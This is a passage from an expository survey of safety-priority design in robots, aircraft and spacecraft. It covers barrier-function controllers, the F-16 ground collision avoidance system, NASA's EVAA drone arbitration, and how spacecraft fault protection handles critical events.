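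Joint, torque and collision limits usually sit together at the top of the ranking. Luo and colleagues put all of them in the base set, which no lower level may relax. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the wall-with-margin barrier to a large manipulator and treats the ends of its actuators' travel the same way. *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on a real robot made of segments joined by flexible racks. The filter keeps the robot 20 mm away from obstacles, stops the racks from bending too far and caps their speed at 30 mm/s. It takes less than 0.6 milliseconds per step on average.

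Putting everything in the base set is simple, but it ranks protecting a gearbox equally with protecting a person. Suppose a motor can deliver 100 newton-metres and the designer caps it at 80 to spare the gearbox. If the arm needs 90 to swing clear of someone's head, the cap prevents it. The designer could instead keep 100 in the base set, because the motor can't exceed it anyway, and move the cap of 80 to a soft level below collision avoidance. The arm would then avoid the person and damage the gearbox instead. On a Universal Robots arm, this would only help up to the factory-set torque limit.

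Limits on motor temperature can also have several layers. In the two-armed household robot of *Nori A3* (2026), each motor cuts out at 60 °C, the point where damage begins, and nobody can change that setting while the robot is running. The control software warns as a motor heats up and shuts down all the motors together at 59 °C, so that the orderly shutdown comes first. A cut-off without such a software layer above it can itself cause harm. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) describes a running robot that fell after about 50 metres when its overheated motors stopped.

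Disney's robot version of the snowman Olaf has a soft temperature limit. Its small neck motors have to hold up a heavy head inside a costume. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) trained its controller by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to raise a numerical score. They turned an 80 °C limit into a barrier by deducting points when the temperature rose too fast as it neared the limit. The controller also lost points for departing from the animators' movements, so the two goals traded off against each other.

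They then had the robot look up and turn its head from side to side. When the controller had been trained without the temperature penalty, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect the motor. With the penalty, the robot kept up the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the final minute. However, the robot gradually lowered its head towards the horizontal, and by the end its joints were off by an average of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees. Drifting that far to cool the motors is acceptable for a performing snowman but would be more serious for a surgical arm.

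### Two rankings tested on real arms

Luo and colleagues tested their chain on a Franka Emika Panda, a torque-controlled arm with seven joints. They envisioned a person holding a handle at the end of the arm, as in physical rehabilitation. The base set held the joint and collision limits. Below it, the first level preserved how the handle responds to a push, the second limited the arm's kinetic energy, and the third preserved the motion of the spare joint. They compared this with a single program that had to keep within the energy limit and otherwise stayed as close as possible to the original torques.

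In one test, the point to which the handle springs back suddenly moved by 0.2 m. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, this put about 4 joules into the virtual spring. The single program kept the energy within its limit throughout but changed the forces at the handle substantially. The chain left those forces exactly as designed and used the spare joint to hold the energy down, but the energy still exceeded the limit for a time.

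In the other test, they applied a virtual force that oscillated between −25 and 25 newtons at 0.6 Hz, and also tried swapping the top two levels of the chain. With energy first, the arm never exceeded the limit but the handle's behaviour suffered, and with the handle first, the reverse happened. Both results held across several values of γ.

The experiment shows that designers can reorder a real arm's priorities without rebuilding its controller, but it is less clear whether they should. The energy limit is meant to protect the person, yet the original order ranks it below task quality. Luo and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody knows the exact limit, since it varies with the contact and the person's body. That uncertainty is a reason not to treat the number as precise, but it could equally justify setting a lower limit and ranking it first. The disturbances also came from software,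 so the tests provide no evidence about injuries.

Maithani, Arab and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, ranked parts of the body instead. Their Franka Research 3 arm followed set paths while a depth camera tracked a person's head and hand 60 times a second. The controller had a hard limit on approaching the head and a soft limit on approaching the hand. They made 40 runs, ten on each of four paths. In 38 of them, the arm was farther on average from the head than from the hand. The controller relaxed the hand's limit in every run. At the peak of this relaxation, it let the gap close 0.2 to 1 m/s faster than the limit allowed.

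The arm consistently avoided the head, but a hand that approached slowly could touch the arm. Maithani and colleagues consider this ideal for working together, since people often want to touch or guide such an arm. They add that a sharp tool would need a much higher penalty on slack. The distances are weak evidence that the ranking caused this difference, because people hold their hands out in front of their heads anyway, and the team did not test the real arm without the ranking.

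### A rover that left its task to protect itself

A ranking can also change while a robot is working. *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities* (2023) describes schemes in which collision avoidance moves up the ranking as a collision gets closer. In *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (2017), Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder tried something similar with self-protection in a simulation of a delivery rover under attack by a drone.

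The rover calculated its risk by averaging four scores, which covered the drone's rate of approach, sound and speed, and the drain on the rover's own battery. When the risk passed a low threshold, the rover "fled", meaning it drove towards its delivery point at double speed. Past a higher threshold it left its route and zigzagged, and past the highest it headed for a refuge. Only the last two responses put self-protection above the task.

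Chiu and colleagues generated 150 sets of starting positions and ran each one under three conditions: with all three responses, with speeding up alone, and with no self-protection. They tested both a persistent drone and a cautious one that gave up when its battery ran low, making 900 runs in all.

| Result out of 150 runs | All three responses | Speeding up only | No self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
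| Delivered, persistent drone | 116 | 138 | 138 |
| Captured, persistent drone | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Delivered, cautious drone | 143 | 145 | 145 |
| Captured, cautious drone | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Leaving the task made the rover less likely to deliver and less likely to survive. Against the persistent drone, the full set of responses saved 8 of the 11 rovers that had been lost without it, but lost 29 that would otherwise have delivered. The way to the refuge sometimes led towards the drone. Some rovers also kept switching between heading for the refuge and heading for the delivery point as their risk score rose and fell, while the drone caught up.

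Chiu and colleagues emphasise that self-protection increased the distance between rover and drone in most of the runs that avoided capture, but that doesn't make up for the captures. Still, the result counts against this design more than against the idea. The rover didn't check whether it could reach the refuge safely. It also had no gap between the thresholds for leaving and resuming its task, which might have stopped it from switching back and forth. Self-protection also had little to add because the rover usually won the race to the delivery point anyway.

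### When the limits contradict each other

Engineers raise three main objections to ranking by equations. One is that the hard constraints may leave no command at all. Maithani and colleagues prove that a robot can be in a safe position from which every available movement breaks some limit, for example when a head and a hand close in from opposite sides. Two limits that are each easy to meet can also become impossible to meet together. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) constructs a case in which this happens one step after a permitted command.

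The usual response is to rank the limits and relax the lower ones. In *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) keep the most important limit strict and break the others as little as possible, in order of importance. They tested this on a four-legged robot walking through areas of differing danger. Under their assumptions, a solution then always exists, but the robot's behaviour depends heavily on the weights, so they added a sampling method to choose them. Morton and Pavone also accept relaxation as practical but warn that it removes the safety guarantee.

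Yang and He instead try to avoid the trap with a controller that compares nine candidate commands, predicts how much room each would leave at the next step, and chooses the one closest to the task that leaves enough room. Another approach is to design limits that the machine can always meet. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) does this for systems whose outputs must each stay within a fixed range. Müller and colleagues did it for Olaf's neck by setting γ so that a motor carrying no load would cool fast enough to satisfy the barrier, even at 85 °C.

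None of these responses fully covers the base set, which has nothing above it and no slack. Luo and colleagues suggest warning the person holding the arm, perhaps through a headset, before the arm reaches such a position. On a factory arm, the sensible fallback is the protective stop in the layer below.

A planner can also relax a limit to serve the task when no emergency requires it. In a test from *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner moves a block towards a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying in a lane. It can meet both limits when the goal is close. When the goal is further away, a planner that must meet both limits stops short, while one that ranks them leaves the lane and continues towards the goal. The ranked planner could have met both limits by stopping short, so it has in effect put the task above the lane. A designer who wants to relax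 limits only when they contradict each other has to leave the goal out of the calculation.

### When the model is wrong

A barrier's guarantee depends on how accurately the robot is modeled. In the wall example, γ = 2 requires the robot to brake at up to 1 m/s². With γ = 5 it could keep its speed until h = 0.1 m, but would then have to brake at 2.5 m/s². If its brakes manage only 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 cm to stop and ends up 2.5 cm inside the margin, whether or not the limit is hard. A smaller γ or a wider margin would help, but a higher penalty on slack would not, because no command can make the brakes stronger.

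*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that plans a fraction of a second ahead and requires each plan to end in a state from which the arm could stay safe indefinitely. In theory the controller never fails, but the paper shows that it can fail in practice, because a neural network has to estimate which states are safe and the solver has to find a plan in time.

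In tests on a real seven-joint Flexiv arm carrying 7.5 kg past an obstacle that existed only in software, the paper's method avoided the obstacle in eight of ten trials. Ordinary planning avoided it in three, and a filter that corrected the plans afterwards avoided it in four. Ten trials are few, and in simulation the filter did about as well as the paper's method. In 72 of the 83 simulated failures, the controller failed to satisfy the safety condition while the network still rated the arm's state as safe. The limits could probably have been met, but the solver didn't find a way in time.

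A bigger safety buffer is the standard response, but it tightens the condition, which Wang and colleagues found could make the problem harder to solve and the solver less stable. A simple stop in a lower layer doesn't depend on the solver, which is a strong reason to keep one.

### When the robot stands still

A robot can obey every limit and still never finish its task. If the cup is directly behind the post, the task pushes the hand forward, the barrier keeps it from getting closer to the post, and the nearest permitted command may be to stay put. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) calls such resting points short of the target "undesirable equilibria" and offers a controller meant to remove them. Even without them, a robot may fail to reach a target behind an obstacle with a hollow in it, or may circle without arriving, as Speedy does in Asimov's story "Runaround".

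Several robots can also block one another. In a simulation of vehicles avoiding each other, *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found deadlock with every barrier method it tested. Its remedy treats two vehicles as stuck if they have kept similar headings for one second, then steers them apart for another second. These escape commands still pass through the safety filter, so avoiding collisions takes priority over ending the deadlock.

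## Aircraft that take control from the pilot, and NASA's drone software that ranks dangers

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014, protects the US Air Force's F-16 fighters against flying into the ground. The pilot flies freely until a crash is seconds away, and then an autopilot takes control, pulls the aircraft clear and hands control back. This method is cruder than that of a robot arm's controller, which can correct each command a little as the arm nears a limit.

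The Air Force needed it because pilots kept flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. A pilot in a tight turn can black out, lose track of which way is up or stare at a target for too long. Between 1992 and 2004, the service had 34 such F-16 crashes, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. Older systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on. Pilots also learned to ignore the frequent false alarms or switched the warnings off, as Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

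### From predicted path to pull-up

The system has a monitor and a controller, as the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape at that moment. It then looks up the height of the ground under that path in an onboard terrain map. If the path would pass too close to the ground, the controller takes over. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times normal gravity), according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot gets control back.

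The monitor checks the escape path rather than the current one, so it doesn't need to step in during a steep dive toward a hillside as long as the aircraft could still pull out.

An invented example shows how long the system can wait before taking over. An F-16 dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. It takes one second to roll level, then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity offsets about 1 g of that pull, and the remaining 4 g levels the aircraft after a further drop of about 137 metres. With a safety buffer of 50 metres, the recovery has to start 287 metres above the ground, or 2.9 seconds before impact. An aircraft limited to a 2 g pull would drop 546 metres while levelling out, so its recovery would have to start at 696 metres, 7 seconds before impact. If a pilot meant to pull out at 400 metres, the 5 g system would not intervene, but the 2 g system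 would already have taken over.

Pulling hard therefore helps prevent nuisance activations as well as crashes into the ground. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) sets out how the FAA could approve such a system for light aircraft. Autopilots in civilian aircraft generally command less than 2 g, according to the paper, but light aircraft are slower and can escape by turning. The paper's system keeps checking whether the aircraft could climb to the left, straight ahead or to the right. It acts only when the last remaining option is about to become impossible, and then flies that one.

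### A simple program that watches a complicated one

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Hook and Skoog describe the main parts in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. An untrusted system, which may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A simple, well-tested program called a runtime monitor checks whether the aircraft has reached a set boundary. If it has, a switch passes control to a trusted recovery controller.

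This design appeals to regulators because nobody has to prove the complicated part safe. They need evidence only about the monitor, the switch and the recovery, which are far smaller. The safety barriers in a robot arm's controller work on a similar principle, but they change the command as little as possible, while this switch replaces it entirely. Full replacement is easier to test, but it makes every mistaken activation more disruptive.

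The approach still relies on the boundary being in the right place, which depends on the terrain map, the sensors and how well the monitor's model matches the real aircraft. In the light-aircraft version that Hook and colleagues studied, the map's compression method was designed to overestimate terrain height, so the stored ground was typically about 15 feet too high. This makes the system less likely to miss a hill but more likely to activate early.

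### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers ranked three requirements for the system, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. Putting the system's purpose last seems odd.

"Do no harm" comes first because a faulty recovery can kill a pilot who was in no danger. If the system can't verify the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off, because pulling up while inverted would fly the aircraft into the ground. "Do not interfere" comes next because pilots disable a system that repeatedly takes control, which leaves them without its protection. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations and on recoveries that resembled the manoeuvres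 the pilots preferred.

The ranking determines what the system does when in doubt. It does nothing unless it can establish both that the danger is real and that acting will help. A factory scanner stops the machine when in doubt, because a needless stop loses only a few seconds of production. An aircraft has no equivalent of standing still, so intervening always carries some risk.

If the ranking were a strict priority, the best system would be one that never activated. It would satisfy the top two requirements perfectly, whereas any real recovery has some chance of doing harm. LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that a system which caused no collisions but rarely prevented one would not be worth its cost. In practice, designers must set thresholds for how much harm and interference they accept in return for protection. A fatal crash involving suppressed braking in a driverless car showed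 the danger of setting these thresholds too far towards non-interference.

### Whether the pilot can refuse

Accounts of the pilot's authority during a recovery seem to conflict. Mark Skoog, who leads autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center and worked on the F-16 system, says in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that "we then take over briefly, lock the pilot out". NASA also describes a system that warns the pilot, then locks the controls if the pilot doesn't respond. But Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says the pilot can override it.

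Both descriptions can be true if the lockout applies to ordinary stick movements while a separate, deliberate action cancels the recovery. Lockheed Martin doesn't explain how its override works, so this is an inference, but it fits the system's purpose. An unconscious pilot may be slumped against the stick, and a disoriented one may be pulling it in the wrong direction. If any push on the stick ended the recovery, the system wouldn't protect the pilots who most need it. But a pilot who is alert and sees that the recovery is a mistake needs a way to stop it.

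The lockout isn't total. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system rolled his F-16 upright and began to pull up. As he came round he added to the pull, and the aircraft responded to at least that input.

So the system may take control without the pilot's approval, but the pilot keeps the authority to override it. This authority is more explicit in the proposed civilian versions. LeClair and colleagues require a disconnect that immediately returns manual control, and NASA's software lets the pilot of a crewed aircraft disengage any emergency takeover.

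### Thirteen pilots

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest published count. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. An earlier AFRL count gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. The totals seem to differ because the organisations published them at different times.

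The VAIL project, a University of Tulsa effort to build open versions of the system, states that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no such crash in more than eight years of use. A rough calculation suggests that this is unlikely to be luck. From 1992 to 2004 the Air Force averaged 2.6 of these crashes a year. Even if the aircraft with the system would otherwise have had only a third as many, about seven would be expected in eight years, and the chance of having none would be around one in a thousand. Changes in training and flying hours could account for some of the improvement, but the individual saves also suggest that the system prevented crashes. According to Air Combat Command, testers had also recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure before the system entered service.

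F-16s still crash for other reasons or without the system. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026 and that the software for that fleet is still in testing. Greet's *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (2026) reports that an American F-16 crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a possible bird strike. The system steers a working aircraft away from the ground, so it can't do much if the engine is wrecked.

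The F-35 received the ground collision avoidance system in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### The same protection in a Cessna

Small private aircraft have a much worse safety record than airliners. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents involving these aircraft in the United States, or about 110 deaths a year. They tested a version that NASA had adapted for light aircraft, evaluating separately how well it protects the aircraft and how often it interferes with the pilot.

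The protection test put a simulated Cessna 172, a common four-seat trainer, in 64,493 random situations above southern California. One autopilot was set to fly the aircraft towards the ground. When the collision-avoidance software predicted a crash, a second autopilot flew the escape. The software activated 49,804 times and the aircraft still hit the ground in 771 of those cases, a protection rate of 98.45%.

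Many of the failures happened near stall speed or in steep mountains. Climbing turns to the left succeeded less often than those to the right (96.61% versus 98.78%), probably because the software's model of the aircraft was less accurate for left turns. Most successful recoveries cleared the ground by more than the required 50 feet, which suggests the software often acted earlier than it had to.

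To measure interference, Hook and colleagues fed the software recorded tracks of Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021. They used 8,241 flight segments, totalling 3,377 hours. The software would have taken over at least once in 34.05% of the segments, and 6,757 times in all, or about twice an hour.

Most of these activations were near runways. The software was set not to activate within a list of rectangular zones around runways. In one month's data, the zones cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but pilots often drifted just outside them while lining up to land. Trainees practising touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again, triggered the software repeatedly.

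The figure overstates the problem somewhat. Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct the aircraft's bank angle and other details from position data, and they left out the wind. They judged some activations to be warranted, including several on a flight where the pilot was practising emergency landings. A few came from faulty altitude readings. The sample also contained many training flights, which spend far more time near the ground than cross-country flights do. Still, nothing suggests that correcting for these factors would reduce two activations an hour to a tolerable rate.

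### When false alarms outweigh the saves

With a protection rate of 98.45%, the software usually works when an aircraft needs it, but a given aircraft would almost never need it. Light aircraft in the United States had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the 2019 fiscal year, according to LeClair and colleagues. If ground-collision avoidance could prevent 26.2% of those, each aircraft would need it about once every 390,000 hours. At two activations an hour, the software would activate nearly 800,000 times for every fatal accident it prevented.

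LeClair and colleagues judge such systems by a risk ratio, borrowed from systems that keep aircraft from hitting each other:

risk ratio = (collisions the system can't prevent + collisions it tries and fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system

A value below one means the system makes flying safer overall. In ten million flight hours without the system, light aircraft would have about 26 fatal accidents of the kind it is meant to prevent. With 98.45% protection, about 0.4 of the 26 would still happen. How many accidents the system would add depends on how often an unneeded activation ends in a fatal crash, which nobody has measured.

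| Unneeded activations | Chance that one is fatal (invented) | Crashes caused | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per hour | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 7.7 |
| 2 per hour | 1 in 1 million | 20 | 0.8 |
| 2 per hour | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

At the measured rate, the software would do more harm than good if more than about one activation in 800,000 were fatal. That is an uncomfortable margin for software that takes the controls of a low, slow aircraft just before landing. Hook and colleagues warn that activations during take-off and landing could endanger an aircraft. The bottom row uses the limit that LeClair and colleagues propose for nuisance activations in cruise over mountains. If the software met that limit throughout a flight, it would be well worth having even if each mistake were fairly dangerous.

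LeClair and colleagues class nuisance activations as minor because, by their definition, the pilot doesn't have to do anything to stay safe. They use a more serious category, erroneous activations, for cases where something has gone wrong, such as an error in the terrain map. The distinction helps trace a fault to a component, but an early pull-up just before touchdown could be dangerous even if the software worked as designed.

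Their proposed limits for the graver category also depend heavily on the pilot. They would allow one erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision per 100,000 hours in cruise and one per 10,000 hours near an airport. Since there is one preventable accident per 390,000 hours, a system at the cruise limit would create nearly four dangerous situations for each accident it could prevent. Pilots would have to recover from about three-quarters of these for the system to cause no more accidents than it prevents, and from about 97% at the airport limit. This is a strong reason to require a disconnect button, and also a reason for concern about pilots' skills. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a light-aircraft safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to flying into the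 ground.

Real flights gave a more encouraging result. LeClair and colleagues describe 53 test flights of NASA's software in a research aircraft, totalling 61.3 hours. The software avoided terrain when the pilots re-created past accidents, and the pilots reported few nuisance activations in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground or around airports. Two activations an hour would have meant more than 120 in total, so chance can't explain the difference. However, the software versions differed, and test pilots on planned flights fly differently from students practising landings. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software, and 61 hours is far too short to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

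The evidence supports giving the system authority in stages. It could take control in cruise, where activations are rarer and there is room to correct a mistake, and stay passive near runways until its designers have dealt with the false alarms. LeClair and colleagues also favour aggressive suppression during take-off and landing. Pilots would then lose protection on approaches in bad weather, where some of the accidents happen. Suppressing the system only near listed official runways would do little for pilots who land on gravel bars and farm strips, because the software would keep activating as they came in to land. Even so, a system that most pilots leave on for most of the flight would save more people than one that covers every landing but annoys pilots into pulling its circuit breaker.

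### Separate monitors and a Moral Compass

In an F-16, saving the aircraft also saves the pilot, so nobody has to decide which matters more. A drone has no one on board, so letting it crash is sometimes the safest option for people, but software that only avoids the ground can't allow that.

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) puts human safety first, then preventing property damage, then completing the mission. Property includes both the aircraft and other people's buildings, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the drone should protect itself or someone else's building. On an uncrewed aircraft, the software may let the drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid hitting a piloted aircraft, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*.

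EVAA extends run-time assurance from one monitor to several. One monitor tracks the ground, another tracks other aircraft, and others handle things such as airspace boundaries and forced landings. Skoog keeps them separate because, he argues, a single program covering every danger would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it supervises. He compares this arrangement to a pilot who looks at the ground, then at the traffic, and judges each in turn.

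Separate monitors can demand opposite manoeuvres. The ground monitor may request a turn towards an approaching aircraft just as the traffic monitor requests a turn towards a mountain. EVAA settles this in a fixed sequence:

1. Each monitor works out what would happen if it did not get control.
2. It scores that consequence with a shared set of "rules of behavior".
3. A selector called the Moral Compass compares the scores and gives control to the monitor with the highest one.
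4. The autopilot flies the manoeuvre that this monitor requested.

The architecture takes its scores from a regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the drone flies. Skoog's interviewers at Aviation Week describe a drone that follows one set of rules over empty country and adopts a city's rules on noise and privacy when it enters the city's airspace.

### A failing drone above a playing field

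Suppose a delivery drone loses power and can glide only to a playing field with people on it, where it would land undamaged, or to an empty quarry, where it would be destroyed. The rules, invented for this example, score a person's death at 1,000, the loss of the drone at 60 and a failed delivery at 5. Each monitor multiplies the score by the probability of the event.

| Monitor | Requested manoeuvre | If it does not get control | Score |
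|---|---|---|---|
| People below | Glide to the quarry | 20% chance of killing someone | 200 |
| Aircraft | Glide to the field | Certain loss of the drone | 60 |
| Delivery | Stay on the route | Certain failure to deliver | 5 |

The Moral Compass gives control to the monitor that protects people on the ground, which crashes the drone in the quarry. No operator has to approve the loss of the drone at the time, because whoever set the scores approved it in advance.

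Now suppose that the field is nearly empty and the chance of killing someone is only 2%. The monitor for people below scores 20 and the aircraft monitor still scores 60, so the drone lands on the field, risking a death to save itself. The ranking that put people first now weighs their safety against the drone's, and the drone protects itself whenever the chance of a death is below 6%.

The rules could restore a strict priority by ranking any risk to a person above any loss of property, but someone would have to choose a cut-off below which a risk to people counts as negligible. An aircraft over inhabited land always poses some risk to people, so without a cut-off, a drone would have to wreck itself to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone.

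The result also depends on the score assigned to losing the drone. If its owner set that score at 250, the drone would glide to the crowded field even at a 20% chance of a death. The manufacturer in Asimov's "Runaround" made the same kind of change when it strengthened an expensive robot's drive to protect itself. Owners will always have a reason to raise that score, which is the best argument for having an outside authority supply the scores. The authority might still choose bad scores, but the owner would not get to decide how much danger strangers should bear to save the drone.

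The selector has two weaknesses. It compares scores but doesn't add them up, so a manoeuvre that would address one danger scored at 90 beats one that would address two scored at 60 each. The winning manoeuvre may also raise another monitor's score, so that control passes back and forth while both dangers get closer, as happened with the simulated delivery rover. Designers could prevent this by letting a monitor take over only if its score exceeds the current one's by some margin, or by having each monitor check whether its manoeuvre would worsen the other dangers. Either change would complicate the selector, whose simplicity is the reason a regulator might accept it.

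A faulty monitor can also take priority if it reports too much danger. Hook and Skoog's design therefore includes an integrity manager, which checks whether the sensor data are consistent with one another and with the aircraft's motion. Skoog says EVAA uses the same code to avoid terrain, aircraft, obstacles and closed airspace, and that his team could probably add weather avoidance to the simulator in under four weeks. Sharing code reduces testing, but one error in it could affect several monitors at once, which partly undoes the benefit of keeping them separate.

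### What has flown and what has not

NASA planned to test EVAA in stages. At first the software would only read the sensors. Next it would fly escape manoeuvres when an operator threw a switch, and then avoid the ground and other aircraft by itself. The remaining monitors, including the one for forced landings, would come last. The team chose a 120-pound drone, the HQ-90, for the flights.

The pandemic stopped the flight tests before they were finished, so the team moved the work to simulators, some in engineers' homes. NASA says that in these simulations the software avoided mid-air collisions far more often than the standards then being considered for small drones would require. The team also checked the forced-landing system's choices, often by visiting the sites, and found them at least as safe as a human pilot's in rural and wilderness areas. This finding doesn't cover towns, where the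 software would most often have to choose between the drone and the people below.

Since then, the ground-avoidance part has flown in the research aircraft that LeClair and colleagues describe, with a pilot on board who could disconnect it. A 2025 study by Hook and colleagues examined the same part in simulation and against recorded flights. There appears to be no published flight test of how the Moral Compass chooses between competing dangers, so the evidence that a drone would sacrifice itself to protect people still comes from the software's design and from simulators.

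## Spacecraft that put the mission above their own safety at critical moments

Unlike a drone over a town, which may have to wreck itself to protect people, a deep-space probe has nobody near it, so its designers only have to weigh its safety against the mission. Most of the time they put the probe's safety first, because a probe that survives can do its work later. But a few maneuvers, such as braking into orbit around a planet, allow no second chance, so engineers decide in advance to put the mission first during them.

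### How a probe normally protects itself

Engineers cannot repair a probe by hand or react quickly when it is far from Earth, so they give it fault protection, which is hardware and software that detect and respond to faults without help. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual design at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Each monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage or a temperature, with a preset threshold. A persistence counter tracks how many consecutive readings have been out of bounds, and the monitor requests a response only once the count passes a limit.

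Suppose a monitor checks a probe's supply voltage once a second and responds after five consecutive readings below 28 volts. A two-second dip when a heater switches on has no effect, but a short circuit triggers a response after about five seconds. Requiring more readings would prevent more false alarms but give a real fault longer to do damage.

Most probes have a general response, called safe mode, for faults that need a diagnosis from Earth. The probe drops its command sequence, the list of timed instructions that controls its activities. It switches off everything non-essential and turns to an orientation in which it will neither overheat nor freeze. It also switches to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but doesn't need precise pointing, and waits for instructions.

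JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's practice, requires a probe to be able to stay in safe mode for a reasonable period, typically two weeks. If the needs of safe mode conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, receiving commands second and transmitting third. Putting reception above transmission makes sense because engineers may still be able to rescue a probe that can receive commands but not transmit.

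*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) reports that the Pluto probe launched in 2006 with 126 rules for checking its own health. One used the fuel tank's pressure and temperature to calculate whether propellant was leaking. Another put the probe into safe mode if its next command sequence had not been loaded, which protected it against a mistake on the ground. Newer spacecraft still use the same basic method. The spacecraft described in *Learning in Orbit* (2026) can enter safe mode because of its battery voltage, battery temperature or electronics temperature. It then powers off its payloads and disables its scheduler.

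Spacecraft often enter safe mode for reasons other than broken hardware. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) lists six times the Saturn probe Cassini did so between 1998 and 2010. Two followed operator errors, two followed cosmic-ray hits, one came from an overly sensitive setting, and one came from a misaligned star sensor. During a quiet cruise, a needless stop like these does little harm beyond losing some time.

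### When the ranking reverses

In *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, Hayden and Tumer (2005) define a critical event as one that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals. They call it "hard" if failure is irreversible and "soft" if engineers may be able to recover. Entering orbit is often a hard critical event, because a probe that doesn't brake in time flies past the planet.

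JPL requires fault protection to ensure that a critical event is completed on time, "with spacecraft safety having lower priority" until the event is over. This change in priority is an override rather than a bypass because fault protection still operates during the event.

A hypothetical example shows why a probe might carry on through a fault at a critical moment. Suppose a successful mission is worth 100 points, a healthy probe that has flown past its planet is worth 5, and a lost probe is worth nothing. If a fault appears during the braking burn, safe mode secures the 5 points, so carrying on is the better choice if it has more than a 5% chance of success. During the cruise, a week in safe mode might lose only one point, so carrying on would need more than a 99% chance.

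A dead probe can't finish a burn either, so the reversal doesn't remove all self-protection. What happens depends on whether a fault is interfering, meaning that the fault or its repair would disrupt the running sequence, or the sequence would disrupt the repair. Switching to a spare heater while the camera takes pictures would normally be non-interfering. Turning the probe towards the Sun while the camera has to point at a moon would be interfering. Morgan sets out what follows in each case:

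| Fault | Ordinary sequence | Critical sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interfering | Can continue during the repair | Can continue during the repair |
| Interfering | Stops, and does not restart by itself | Pauses for the repair, then continues |

The main difference is in the bottom row. After an ordinary sequence stops, engineers want to understand the fault before anything moves again, much as a factory requires a person to reset a robot cell. A critical event leaves no time for that, so a probe that is normally fail-safe must be nearly fail-operational for a few hours or days.

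JPL also normally requires that a response triggered by a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft or the mission. During critical events this requirement becomes only a goal, presumably because interrupting a burn is risky however carefully the software does it. Engineers may disable some monitors during the event to make false alarms rarer. If one bad sensor could cause a false alarm that cancels a critical sequence, JPL requires independent detections to agree before the response can begin.

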